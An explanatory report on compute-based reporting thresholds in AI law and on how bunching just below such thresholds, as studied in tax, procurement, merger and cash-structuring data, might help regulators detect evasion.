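# Threshold evasion as a detection signal in AI oversight

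## What is a reporting threshold, and what counts as evading one?

A reporting threshold is a fixed quantity above which a person or firm must report to a public authority or accept further duties. An American bank files a report when a customer brings in more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The US greenhouse gas rules of 2009 set the threshold for most industrial sites at 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Since 2023 lawmakers have written similar thresholds into rules on artificial intelligence, based on the amount of computation used to train a model.

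Anyone who wants to avoid the report can stay under the threshold or appear to, which sometimes leaves a recognizable pattern. A customer who deposits $9,900 every Tuesday looks odder to a bank clerk than one who deposits $4,000. Bank investigators have used such patterns for decades to decide whom to look at more closely, and an AI regulator might try the same.

Regulators tolerate avoidance because a fixed threshold is easy to administer. It also spares small actors. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which covers the most powerful AI models, aims to track serious risks while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A threshold is also simple to apply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) argue for conditions that are easy to check, since many companies have to work out for themselves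 whether the law applies to them. Finally, companies can know a numerical threshold in advance. California requires a yearly review of its AI definitions, and the reviewers must prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers tell before training whether the law applies.

Anyone who knows a reporting threshold in advance can plan around it. A vaguer rule, such as "report any model that could do serious harm", would be harder to evade, but also much harder to obey or enforce.

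### Why compute became the line for AI

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip of the mid-2020s, performs at most about 10^15 FLOP a second at the precision usual in training. At that speed, one chip would need about 317 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips would need under twelve days to reach 10^25 FLOP and nearly four months to reach 10^26. Real training takes longer because chips don't sustain their top speed.

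The European Commission gives a practical reason for using training compute as the measure. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) multiplied by the number of training examples, so a developer who doubles the size of the model and halves the data ends up with about the same figure. Separate limits on size and data would encourage developers to make that trade to stay under one of them, and a single limit on compute removes the incentive. Developers can also estimate compute early, because they have to reserve chips long before a large run begins. The chips have an owner and an electricity bill, so in principle some evidence of the figure exists outside the developer's own files.

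Compute is a crude measure of danger, though, and the European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. Its guidelines include the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech. That is ten times the Commission's indicative threshold of 10^23 for a "general-purpose" model, meaning one that competently handles a wide range of tasks, yet the model isn't general-purpose. A model below the threshold can also be very capable. And because methods improve, a developer who learns to get the same ability out of half the operations may drop below a threshold without intending to.

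When officials set these thresholds, they also consider who would fall above and below them. The European Commission changed its lower threshold after a public consultation. Several of its reference examples took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, but they came from academic groups and research non-profits, and the Commission judged them unrepresentative of the models the law should cover.

### The AI thresholds and whom they cover

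The best-known early AI threshold came from President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state law still uses the 10^26 figure.

| Law | Compute line | Further tier | Start | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None by revenue | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
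| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2027, some duties 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

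The European Union's threshold is a tenth of the American ones. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official text as of 27 July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The model is then classed as having systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Providers of general-purpose models below the threshold have lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data.

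These duties apply to models offered in the EU, wherever they were trained. An American or Chinese company has the same obligations as a French one when it offers a model in the EU, and it must appoint a representative in the EU before offering it there. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the act may also cover models a company uses only in-house, so keeping a model unreleased may not avoid these duties.

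A provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission after crossing the threshold, or after learning that it will. The guidelines expect providers to estimate their total before the main training run starts, so a notice can be due before any training has happened. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. The provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the class, but it bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply in the meantime. Safeguards it has added or promised don't count as an argument.

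The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as one with systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Since 2 August 2026 it can also enforce these rules with fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

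California sets two thresholds, one for computing power and one for revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad model using more than 10^26 operations, counting computing power the developer intends to use. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The California Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027, and it quoted the same figures when it asked for public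 comment in 2026.

New York and Illinois have copied both numbers, but neither law is in force yet. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies from 1 January 2027 to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, except for academic research at New York universities. An earlier version used a compute test to decide which developers were "large", but the legislature replaced it with California's revenue test, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

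Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a similar law on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from January 2027, and to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly outside audit from 2028. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies the law covers.

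The revenue tier changes who has a reason to avoid the compute threshold. In California, the civil penalty for missing reports or false statements applies only to large frontier developers, and the main penalty clauses in New York and Illinois have the same limit. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that crosses 10^26 FLOP takes on some duties but risks little if it neglects them. The pressure to stay below the threshold therefore falls mostly on high-revenue companies, which everybody is already watching. Europe has no such revenue tier, so a small company at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP takes on all the systemic-risk duties. If small developers are trimming their training runs to stay under a threshold, it seems more likely to be the European one.

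### Five ways to end up below the line

A figure just under a threshold can come about in at least five ways, and people often run them together.

Structuring means splitting one activity into parts that each fall below a reporting threshold to avoid the report. A man with $27,000 in cash who deposits $9,000 on each of three days, so that the bank won't file a report, is structuring. In the United States that is a federal crime even if he earned the money honestly. The AI version, compute structuring, means splitting or reshaping training work so that no part of it triggers a compute threshold. For example, a company might train one model in three stages of 4 × 10^25 FLOP and book each stage to a different subsidiary. None of the four AI laws makes the splitting itself an offence, but they do count much of this split compute together. If the stages count as a single model under the relevant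 law, the company has crossed the threshold and breaks the law by not reporting.

Designing to the threshold is lawful. A company that could afford a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations uses 9.5 × 10^25 instead to stay outside SB 53. It hides nothing, because the model really did take less compute. Unlike the three cash deposits, which still total $27,000, the smaller run has no uncounted compute to add back. This may not make the public any safer, since the company could make up the difference with better data or methods and end up with about the same model.

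Moving abroad is also usually lawful, provided the regulated activity moves too. A laboratory that moves its training to a country with no threshold, and sells only there, has no duty to notify the EU. If it moves its training but still sells in the EU, it must notify, and failing to do so is a breach. Whether relocation lawfully avoids reporting therefore depends on what triggers the particular law. In the EU the trigger is sale there, and in New York it is any development, deployment or operation in the state.

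Underreporting means giving a false figure or leaving out one that the law requires. For example, a developer whose run took 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP might record it as 9 × 10^24 and send no notice. This is unlawful where a duty to report exists, and in the EU a provider that fails to notify risks both a fine and designation. A wrong figure doesn't prove that the provider lied, because the European Commission accepts approximations when precise information isn't available, as long as the provider describes how it made them.

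The last case, and surely the most common, is being below the threshold for unrelated reasons. A university group stops at 10^22 FLOP because its grant has run out. That is lawful, and there is nothing to investigate. If a regulator flags the group anyway, that is a false alarm, because the group was not evading anything.

Tax lawyers use "avoidance" for lawful ways of escaping a tax and "evasion" for unlawful ones. By that usage, underreporting is evasion, and so is structuring where the law forbids the split or adds the parts together. Designing to the threshold and genuinely moving abroad are avoidance. A regulator with only a list of figures can't apply this distinction, because an entry of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP could come from any of the five. Telling them apart requires knowing the developer's reason for the number and whether the number is true, and the list contains neither.

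### What an AI registry is, and what it could add

An AI registry is an official record of AI models, developers or computing clusters, compiled from compulsory reports. A full registry would record who trained each model and when, how much compute the training took, how the developer arrived at that figure, and whose chips were used. For each computing cluster, it would record the owner, location and capacity.

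Parts of such a record already exist in law. The EU's notifications contain each model's estimated training compute, if above 10^25 FLOP, and the method used to estimate it. New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. Those statements must name the company, its offices, its main owners and its contact people. New York's law does not list training compute among the required items, although the state office that collects the statements can ask for more. A company that files false information faces a penalty of $1,000 a day until it corrects the error, which is small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

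A registry that only takes reports on models above a threshold has no record of models kept below it to avoid reporting. In the EU, where the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a model at 9 × 10^24 has no entry. Providers whose estimate falls short of the threshold should keep monitoring their compute, but they report nothing unless the total later reaches it. According to the European Commission, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources they used, and the EU's AI Office can ask for it. This partly closes the gap by letting the office check models just below the threshold, with a large exception for models under free and open-source licences. The three American state laws create no comparable right to ask about models below 10^26 FLOP.

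Signs of avoidance are useful only if the regulator learns something new from them. They would not be useful if the same pattern were just as common among people who are avoiding nothing, or if the regulator already knew everything the pattern could reveal. Banks have millions of customers whom no official has ever heard of, so a run of $9,900 deposits can draw attention to someone new. Few companies can use 10^26 operations on one model, and most of them are famous, so the regulator gains nothing by learning that one of them exists. It would gain a great deal by learning that the company had trained a model nobody had heard of, or that three modest runs were really one large one.

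## What can a pile-up just below a threshold prove?

An official can learn little from one figure just under a threshold, but can learn more from a few thousand figures by comparing how many fall just under it with how many one would expect there. Economists call an unusual concentration of cases just below a threshold bunching. The excess mass is the number of cases there beyond what one would expect from the rest of the distribution. The method largely goes back to Saez (2010), *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, and economists have since applied it to company size rules, public contracts and mergers as well as taxes.

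### Measuring the excess

Spain's tax authority has a special unit for companies with more than €6 million in yearly revenue. Companies on either side of that line face the same taxes and paperwork, but the unit has more auditors per company, and they are better qualified. A company that hides income therefore has a reason to report a little less than €6 million. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, looked for signs of this in the 1995 to 2007 accounts of 285,570 companies with reported revenue between €3 million and €9 million.

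They sorted the firms into bins about €60,000 wide and counted the firms in each. There are more small companies than large ones, so the counts fall as revenue rises. Near €5.7 million they start to climb instead, and they drop again after €6 million. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez set aside the bins around the line, where avoidance would have distorted the counts, and fitted a smooth curve to all the others. The curve was a polynomial, a sum of powers of revenue, which is flexible enough to follow most smooth distributions. They then extended it across the gap. For each bin they had set aside, the curve gives a predicted count, meaning the number of firms that would have been there if the special unit had not existed. The excess mass, B, adds up the differences over the bins just below the line:

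B = Σ (F_j − P_j)

F_j is the number of firms actually in bin j, and P_j is the number the curve predicts.

A raw count of firms is hard to compare across countries, so economists usually divide B by the average predicted count per bin. Multiplying the result by the bin width converts it to an amount of revenue. In Spain this was €94,000, meaning the surplus below the line was as large as the number of firms normally found in a €94,000 range of revenue. Averaged over all the firms that had a reason to move, including those that didn't, that is a cut of about 1.6% in reported revenue. The firms that did move cut their reported revenue by much more, between €276,000 and €520,000.

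Firms that move down also leave a gap above the line. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, used such a gap in tax data from Pakistan. When crossing a line raises the tax on a person's whole income, someone earning slightly above it can end up with less money than someone earning slightly below it. Nobody with full control over their income would choose to be just above the line. The people still there either couldn't move or didn't bother, so their number shows how common such inertia is. The same logic applies to a reporting threshold, because crossing it triggers the whole duty at once.

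The gap also helps to decide how many bins to exclude. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez raised the upper limit of the excluded region until the number of firms missing above the line roughly matched the surplus below it, which put the limit at about €6.53 million.

Detecting a pile-up just below a threshold requires data on cases both above and below it. Spanish companies must file accounts whatever their size, so their filings provide this data. The EU's notifications of AI models cover only those above the threshold, so they can't reveal a surplus below it.

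### How much depends on the curve

Nobody has observed the Spanish economy of those years without the special unit, so the accuracy of the predicted counts depends on the curve. The World Bank's *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, a guide for beginners, names two assumptions behind the method. The first is that people move in only one direction and not very far. The second is that, without the threshold, the counts would have followed a smooth shape that can be estimated from the outlying bins. The guide calls the smoothness assumption crucial and possibly quite strong.

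Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) took this objection furthest in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*. They showed that if the underlying income distribution can take any shape, the size of a pile-up can't be used to infer how strongly people respond to a tax. The same pile-up could come from many people who were just above the threshold and moved a little, or from a few who moved a long way. The data can't distinguish these cases because they don't include the incomes people would have had without the threshold.

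Reasonable curves can give different estimates of the same pile-up. Song (2024), in *Identification and Inference in General Bunching Designs*, reanalysed Saez's data on American married couples using two curves. The usual method gave an excess of 1.29% of taxpayers, and Song's correction gave 1.60%, about a quarter more. The correction also raised the estimated elasticity, which measures how much reported income responds to tax rates, from 0.30 to 0.41. The usual elasticity estimate itself fell from 0.44 to 0.30 as the degree of the fitted polynomial rose from seven to ten. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, found that standard methods overstated bunching among charities, and corrected this by following the same charities over time.

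A pile-up can also arise because people like round numbers and lawmakers often put thresholds on them. A cluster just under 100 million pesos might reflect only budgeting habits. *Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) uses a setting that separates such habits from evasion. Colombian public bodies may use quick, less competitive procedures for purchases below certain values. The law expresses those values in minimum wages and varies them with the size of the buyer's budget, so in pesos each threshold moves every January, by between 3.5% and 23%, while the round numbers stay fixed.

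The clusters moved with the thresholds. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño counted 49,631 surplus purchases just below the lower threshold, or 86% of all purchases in the top five percent of the range below it. Below the higher threshold, where open tenders begin, the surplus was 3,157 purchases, or 63%. They found no surplus at the previous year's threshold, or for consulting contracts, where the choice of procedure doesn't depend on value. In Chile, which has similar rules, purchases stopped clustering at one cutoff after a 2024 reform abolished it.

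After tests like these, it is hard to argue that nobody was moving below the threshold. The objection about the curve still applies to estimates of how many moved, but the Colombian design helps here too, because counts from agencies with a different threshold can replace the curve. That comparison gave nearly the same totals. AI regulators can't run either test yet, because the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 are round numbers and haven't changed. Any change that legislators make would create an opportunity to test.

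Pile-ups are also harder to detect when there are few cases. If a regulator expects 40 cases and sees 60, chance alone would produce a count that high less than once in a hundred times. If the regulator expects 4 and sees 6, the proportion is the same, but chance would produce a count that high about one time in five. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (Huang, 2026) shows that when few people move in response to a threshold, the standard estimate of the response can be zero. When the count of movers is zero, the usual margin of error is also zero, so the wrong estimate looks exact. Any test on AI models would face this problem, since so few of them come near the thresholds.

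### From the group to a single filing

Suppose a regulator expects 40 filings in the band just below a line and finds 60. The surplus is 20. A filing drawn at random from the band then has a one-in-three chance of having been moved there:

(60 − 40) / 60 = 1/3

Now suppose that one mover in five is hiding a harm that the report would have exposed, and the others only wanted to avoid the paperwork. The chance that the filing hides a harm is then 1/3 × 1/5, or one in fifteen. An inspector who opened all 60 files would find 40 false alarms, 16 people who had only avoided the paperwork, and 4 who were hiding the kind of harm the law was written to catch.

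A one-in-fifteen chance of finding a hidden harm is useful only if it beats the rate inspectors already achieve. If they find a harm in one of every hundred filings they pick at random, the rate in the band is almost seven times higher, and it makes sense to start there. If they already find one in fifteen, the flag adds nothing. The one-in-fifteen figure also depends on the curve's prediction of 40 filings. If the curve had predicted 50, the chance that a filing had moved would be one in six, and the chance of a hidden harm would be one in thirty.

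The one-in-three chance applies equally to every filing in the band. A pile-up can show that a group contains avoiders without showing which members they are. Better statistics won't identify them, because the calculation uses nothing about a filing except its position. A larger sample makes the estimate of one third more precise without moving any particular filing's chance towards zero or one.

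The World Bank guide describes how a regulator can learn about the movers as a class without being able to identify any of them. Say the 60 filings in the band average 14 customer complaints each, and filings further from the line suggest that the 40 who belong there should average 10. The band has 840 complaints in total, and the 40 account for 400 of them. The remaining 440 belong to the 20 movers, who therefore average 22, more than twice as many as their neighbours.

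Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño applied this kind of subtraction to the Colombian contracts. Purchases that buyers had moved below the tender threshold attracted 3.52 bidders on average, against 6.97 for purchases just above it. The winning bids were 4.6% below the estimated price, against 8.7% for purchases just above the threshold. Of the moved purchases, 46.2% ended up above the threshold anyway, because Colombian law allows a buyer to enlarge a contract by up to half after awarding it. The avoidance cost the public about 84 billion pesos in lost discounts over the period, an estimate that doesn't require accusing any one mayor.

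To judge individual filings, the regulator needs a second piece of information about each one. Suppose a contract clause is three times as common among movers as among everybody else. Based on the pile-up alone, a filing in the band has odds of one to two of having moved. If it contains the clause, the odds become three to two, a probability of 60%. Two independent signs of that strength would raise the probability to about 82%.

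### Smaller companies, or companies that look smaller?

A surplus below the line might mean that people did less of the regulated activity or that they reported less of it. Saez's original results suggested underreporting. He found clear bunching at the first income level where the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American subsidy for low earners, changes its terms, but only among the self-employed. Employers report their employees' wages to the tax office, while self-employed people largely report their own income. Saez showed that a simple model of tax evasion could account for the pattern.

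Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez looked at what companies in Spain spent per euro of revenue to test whether those just below the threshold had held back production or hidden sales. If firms had held back production, those just below the threshold would be unusually productive ones that would otherwise have outgrown it. They would need fewer materials and less labour for the same sales, so both kinds of spending, as a share of revenue, would step up at the threshold. If firms had only hidden sales, both shares would look too high just below the threshold and step down there. Instead, materials fell from almost 80% of revenue to 78%, while wages rose from 10% to 11%. That fits firms that hid sales, exaggerated their purchases and paid some wages off the books.

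These patterns can't prove the cause, as Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez acknowledge, but they are hard to explain as honest restraint. Firms also didn't bunch at a different revenue limit, below which the corporate tax rate was five percentage points lower, so they seem to have worried more about auditors than about the tax rate.

Two other Spanish results make bunching less useful for finding evaders. Firms below the line reported taxable profits of about 5% of revenue and firms above it about 6%, and the gap was nearly as wide far from the line as close to it. A firm with €4 million in revenue was apparently understating its profits much as a firm at €5.9 million was. But the smaller firm was already outside the special unit's reach and had no reason to bunch, so the only evaders in the pile-up are those who would otherwise have crossed the line.

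Bunching was also strongest among firms that sell mainly to other businesses, such as metal manufacturers, and weakest among retailers, restaurants and hotels. The measure that gave €94,000 overall gave €110,000 to €150,000 for some of the business suppliers and €60,000 to €70,000 for retailers and restaurants. Business customers keep invoices to claim tax credits, so extra auditors have something to check, whereas diners who pay cash keep no such record. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez point out that evasion may well be higher in restaurants than in metalworking. If so, bunching was small where evasion was common, because firms there had less to fear from an audit.

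In Spain, the surplus was roughly 30% of the number of firms expected between €5.7 million and the threshold. By the earlier arithmetic, a firm in that range, the most suspicious part of the distribution, had a little under a one-in-four chance of having moved there.

France offers a clearer way to tell real change from false reporting, because two sets of records exist for the same companies. Once a French firm reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council (an elected body that represents staff) and a profit-sharing scheme, among other duties. Far more firms declare 49 employees than 50. Economists had taken this to mean that companies were refusing to grow, and one group estimated that the rules cost 3.4% of GDP.

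Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, compared the workforce numbers that firms declare on a tax form with payroll records. A wrong number on the form brings no tax penalty, but mistakes in payroll records, which list each employee's dates and hours, lead to heavy fines. When the researchers rebuilt every firm's headcount from payroll, using the same definition as the tax form, the spike at 49 employees disappeared.

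The share of firms that declared fewer people than they had on the payroll rose sharply at the threshold, from about 50% to 70%. Firms with 50 real employees were suddenly more likely to understate by one, firms with 51 by two, and so on, as one would expect if they were aiming for 49. Askenazy and colleagues could still detect this pattern among firms with more than 70 employees, though it's harder for a company that size to pass as one with 49.

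Understating headcount also helped firms avoid having a works council. The share of firms with one jumped from around 25% to 60% once the declared headcount passed 49, but hardly changed when the real headcount did. Trade unions looking for companies that ought to have a works council see only the declared figure, because the legal workforce is hard to calculate and isn't public. Companies that understated their size kept growing about as fast as the others, so the earlier conclusion that the threshold was holding back the growth of French businesses looks at least partly doubtful.

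Even with payroll data, a mismatch between a firm's declared headcount and its payroll headcount proves little on its own. Only 10% to 20% of firms declared exactly their payroll headcount, and 20% to 40% overstated it. If half of the firms at the threshold would have understated their size anyway, through carelessness or a different way of counting, then only about 20 of every 70 that did so were responding to the threshold. A firm that wrongly declares exactly 49 deserves more suspicion than one that wrongly declares 46.

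A cluster of declared compute totals just under 10^25 FLOP would raise the same problem. In France, settling whether companies were actually smaller or had only reported smaller numbers required a second record that firms had strong reasons to get right.

### Did the deals below the line do harm?

American merger law is a rare case where researchers also asked whether the companies avoiding a threshold were the ones the law was meant to catch. Companies must notify the antitrust agencies before a merger if its value exceeds a threshold, which the Federal Trade Commission updates every year. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals than expected just below it. If that estimate is right, 40 of every 140 deals in that band had been moved there, and the rest were ordinary small deals.

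Their 2021 summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, also titled *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, describes the design, which covers deals by US firms from 2001 to 2019. As in Colombia, the surplus moved each year with the threshold, and it didn't appear at the following year's value. It also didn't appear among hotel and real estate deals, which are exempt from notification whatever their size.

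A buyer can't set a lower price alone, because the seller has to agree to it. Kepler and colleagues found that deals just under the line paid lower premiums and compensated the seller's managers in other ways. These deals were more likely to keep the target's chief executive in a job, to pay entirely in cash, and to include earnouts, which are later payments that depend on how the business performs and leave more room for judgment about what the deal is worth today. These features are some of the additional evidence a regulator would need to conclude that a particular deal was more likely to have been priced to stay under the line.

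They had several kinds of evidence of harm. Deals just below the line more often joined direct competitors, especially in the same state and in industries with few firms. Those buyers have the most to fear from a review. When such a deal between competitors became public, the share prices of rival companies rose. A merger that weakens competition lets every firm in the market charge more, whereas one that only made the buyer more efficient should hurt its rivals. In retail, where detailed price data exist, prices of the affected products rose after the deal relative to other products.

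This is about as strong as evidence from bunching gets, but it still concerns averages. Rising share prices across a set of deals are consistent with many mildly harmful mergers or a few very harmful ones, so the study doesn't provide an equivalent of the one-in-five figure in the example above. It does give reason to think that avoiders were worse than average, which must be true for the flag to be useful. When the Federal Trade Commission looked into unreported deals in 2020, it asked about every unreported acquisition since 2010 by Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, rather than working through the deals just under the reporting threshold.

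Deals whose size nobody manipulated may do as much harm as those deliberately kept below the threshold. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* covers unreported mergers with listed targets, where manipulation of the deal's size was unlikely. Compared with reported mergers, these also led to less research spending, fewer patents and weaker competition. Other deals go unreported because the law measures them by the book value of the assets, and accounting rules leave out most of the intangible assets a company creates for itself. Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024), in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital*, found that hundreds of acquisitions a year go unreported for this reason, mostly in pharmaceuticals and technology. A search for bunching would miss them, because their measured value falls below the threshold without anyone adjusting it.

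### What happens once the regulator announces the flag

A regulator who starts treating the band below a threshold as suspicious has to expect avoiders to react, because they read the rules. In the Spanish case, if the tax authority announced that it would audit every firm reporting between €5.7 million and €6 million as closely as firms above the threshold, the threshold would in effect move to €5.7 million.

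When the threshold was €6 million, a firm with true revenue of €6.4 million had to hide €400,000 to avoid the special unit. Now that the threshold is €5.7 million, it has to hide €700,000, which is more than the €520,000 that Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimated as the upper limit of the response. It would probably report honestly, or at least accept the auditors. A firm at €6.1 million has to hide €400,000 instead of €100,000, and some firms would do that. A firm at €5.8 million, which was already below the old threshold, now has a reason to hide revenue to get below the new one. Over time, a new cluster of somewhat different firms would form just below €5.7 million.

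Announcing a flag is useful mainly because moving further below the threshold to avoid it is difficult. In Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez's model, concealment gets harder as the hidden amount grows. A firm may need a second set of books or have to turn away customers who want to pay by card, and each missing sale can show up in some customer's records. The chance of detection rises faster than the amount hidden. A firm moves down only if doing so is less trouble than the scrutiny it avoids, so a wider flagged band deters the firms that would have to move furthest.

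A developer that actually limits its training run has to give up compute to move further below the threshold. If it planned 9.5 × 10^25 operations to stay under 10^26 and now feels obliged to stop at 7 × 10^25, it loses about a quarter of the run's compute. The regulator no longer notices the developer, but the training run is smaller. A developer that only has to enter a smaller number on a form gives up almost nothing by moving down until somebody can check the number.

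A flag keeps more of its value if avoiders don't know where the band ends, or if inspectors check only some of the cases inside it. An avoider who doesn't know how far below the threshold is safe must either risk being flagged or move further down than necessary. But a secret band is hard to reconcile with a threshold that companies are meant to know in advance.

There is little direct evidence on announced flags. The closest evidence comes from tax authorities that began checking one figure and then saw the evasion shift to another. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez cite research from Ecuador, where firms shifted to misstating things that were harder to verify, such as their costs, when the authorities could better verify their revenue. In the United States, when card companies began reporting small businesses' card sales to the tax office, the businesses reported higher expenses, and their taxable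 income hardly changed.

Unlike watching the band just below a threshold, comparing a declaration with someone else's records still works when the declared figure is much lower. A Cato Institute research brief describes a tax authority that compared firms' returns with third-party records and wrote to the firms whose figures disagreed. In 24% of filings, the return showed less revenue than the outside records. This check identifies individual firms and works for companies of any size. But as the Ecuadorian firms found, it covers only the figures for which an outside record exists.

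## What have cash-reporting laws shown about splitting payments?

American banks create an outside record of this kind when they file a currency transaction report, which they must do if a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The report gives the name, address and identity number of the person at the counter, and of anyone that person was acting for. Casinos and money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and money transmitters, must file them too. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which keeps them in a database that police, prosecutors and tax investigators can search. Filing a report does not accuse anyone of wrongdoing, and grocery shops, restaurants and petrol stations are among the businesses that appear in them most often.

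*Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes in detail how the system grew. The Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 in 1972. In 1987, to deal with people who were splitting their cash, it told banks to treat several cash deposits in a day as one if they knew that the deposits were made by or for the same person. The rule triggers a report when a customer deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon, but not when a customer deposits $9,000 on each of three days or $9,000 at each of three banks on the same day.

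Banks cover part of that gap with the suspicious activity report, which Congress authorized in 1992 and which depends on the bank's judgment. A bank must file one when transactions add up to at least $5,000 and it has reason to suspect, among other things, that the customer arranged them to escape the cash report. The bank may not tell the customer. So the three-day depositor avoids the routine report but may become the subject of a more damaging one. Many of the officials GAO interviewed saw this as part of the system's value, because criminals know about the $10,000 threshold and trying to stay under it makes them behave in ways that banks notice.

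### The crime of splitting

Structuring has been a federal crime in its own right since 1986. The current law is Title 31, section 5324 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. It applies only if the person acted "for the purpose of evading" a report. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the person was breaking another federal law at the same time or the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

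FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that the regulatory definition of structuring covers cash transactions in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, by one person or several. The total need not pass $10,000 at any single bank on any single day. If the definition didn't also require an intent to evade the reporting rules, it would make criminals of most people who use cash.

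The Supreme Court considered how much the defendant must know in a case that began with a gambling debt. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a debt of $160,000 playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada, and the casino gave him a week to pay. He came back with $100,000 in cash. Staff told him that the casino and banks had to report cash payments above $10,000. Ratzlaf then bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each, every one from a different local bank.

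The defendant plainly knew about the reports and meant to avoid them, but the trial judge had told the jury that it didn't matter whether he knew that splitting the money was illegal. The U.S. Supreme Court (1994) overturned his conviction by five votes to four. The penalty clause at the time punished only people who broke the law "willfully", and the majority read this to mean that the government had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful. The majority wasn't willing to assume that anyone who avoids a cash report must know he is doing wrong. One of its examples was a small business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to lower the risk of a tax audit.

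Congress responded within the year by giving the structuring section its own penalty clause, which omits the word "willfully". Prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant knew about the reporting duty and split the cash to get around it, but not that he knew splitting it was a crime. The business owner in the justices' example could therefore go to prison.

### How many reports, and who reads them

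Institutions filed 20.5 million cash reports and 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in the 2024 fiscal year, according to FinCEN (2025). For 2025, two members of Congress, French Hill and Warren Davidson, cited figures of about 21.5 million and 4.8 million in a letter to FinCEN that the law firm Orrick (2026) summarized.

GAO counts more than 500,000 suspicious activity reports in 2023 about structuring, or keeping transactions below the cash threshold. That is roughly one in nine of the 4.6 million suspicious activity reports FinCEN received that fiscal year. GAO also counts more than 900,000 structuring activities a year from 2019 to 2023, but one report can list several activities, so that figure can't be converted into a share of reports.

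Law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to access only about 5.4% of the more than 167 million cash reports that institutions filed in the ten fiscal years to 2023. That share overstates how many of the accessed reports people read, since an investigator can download 5,000 in one batch. It also leaves out reports viewed only on the portal's search screen, which shows some of a report's contents without recording an access. Agencies accessed structuring reports through the portal more than 450,000 times a year between 2019 and 2022. That count includes repeat visits and older reports, but it suggests that agencies use structuring reports much more heavily, per report, than cash reports.

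Nearly all the agencies with access told GAO that they use the cash reports. They mostly use them to look up people they already suspect. About 91% of agencies at least occasionally search the reports for leads in existing investigations, and 47% do so as standard practice in every case. Agencies start cases from the reports much less often. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, opened about 35 cases a year from cash reports between 2020 and 2022, or fewer than two per million reports filed.

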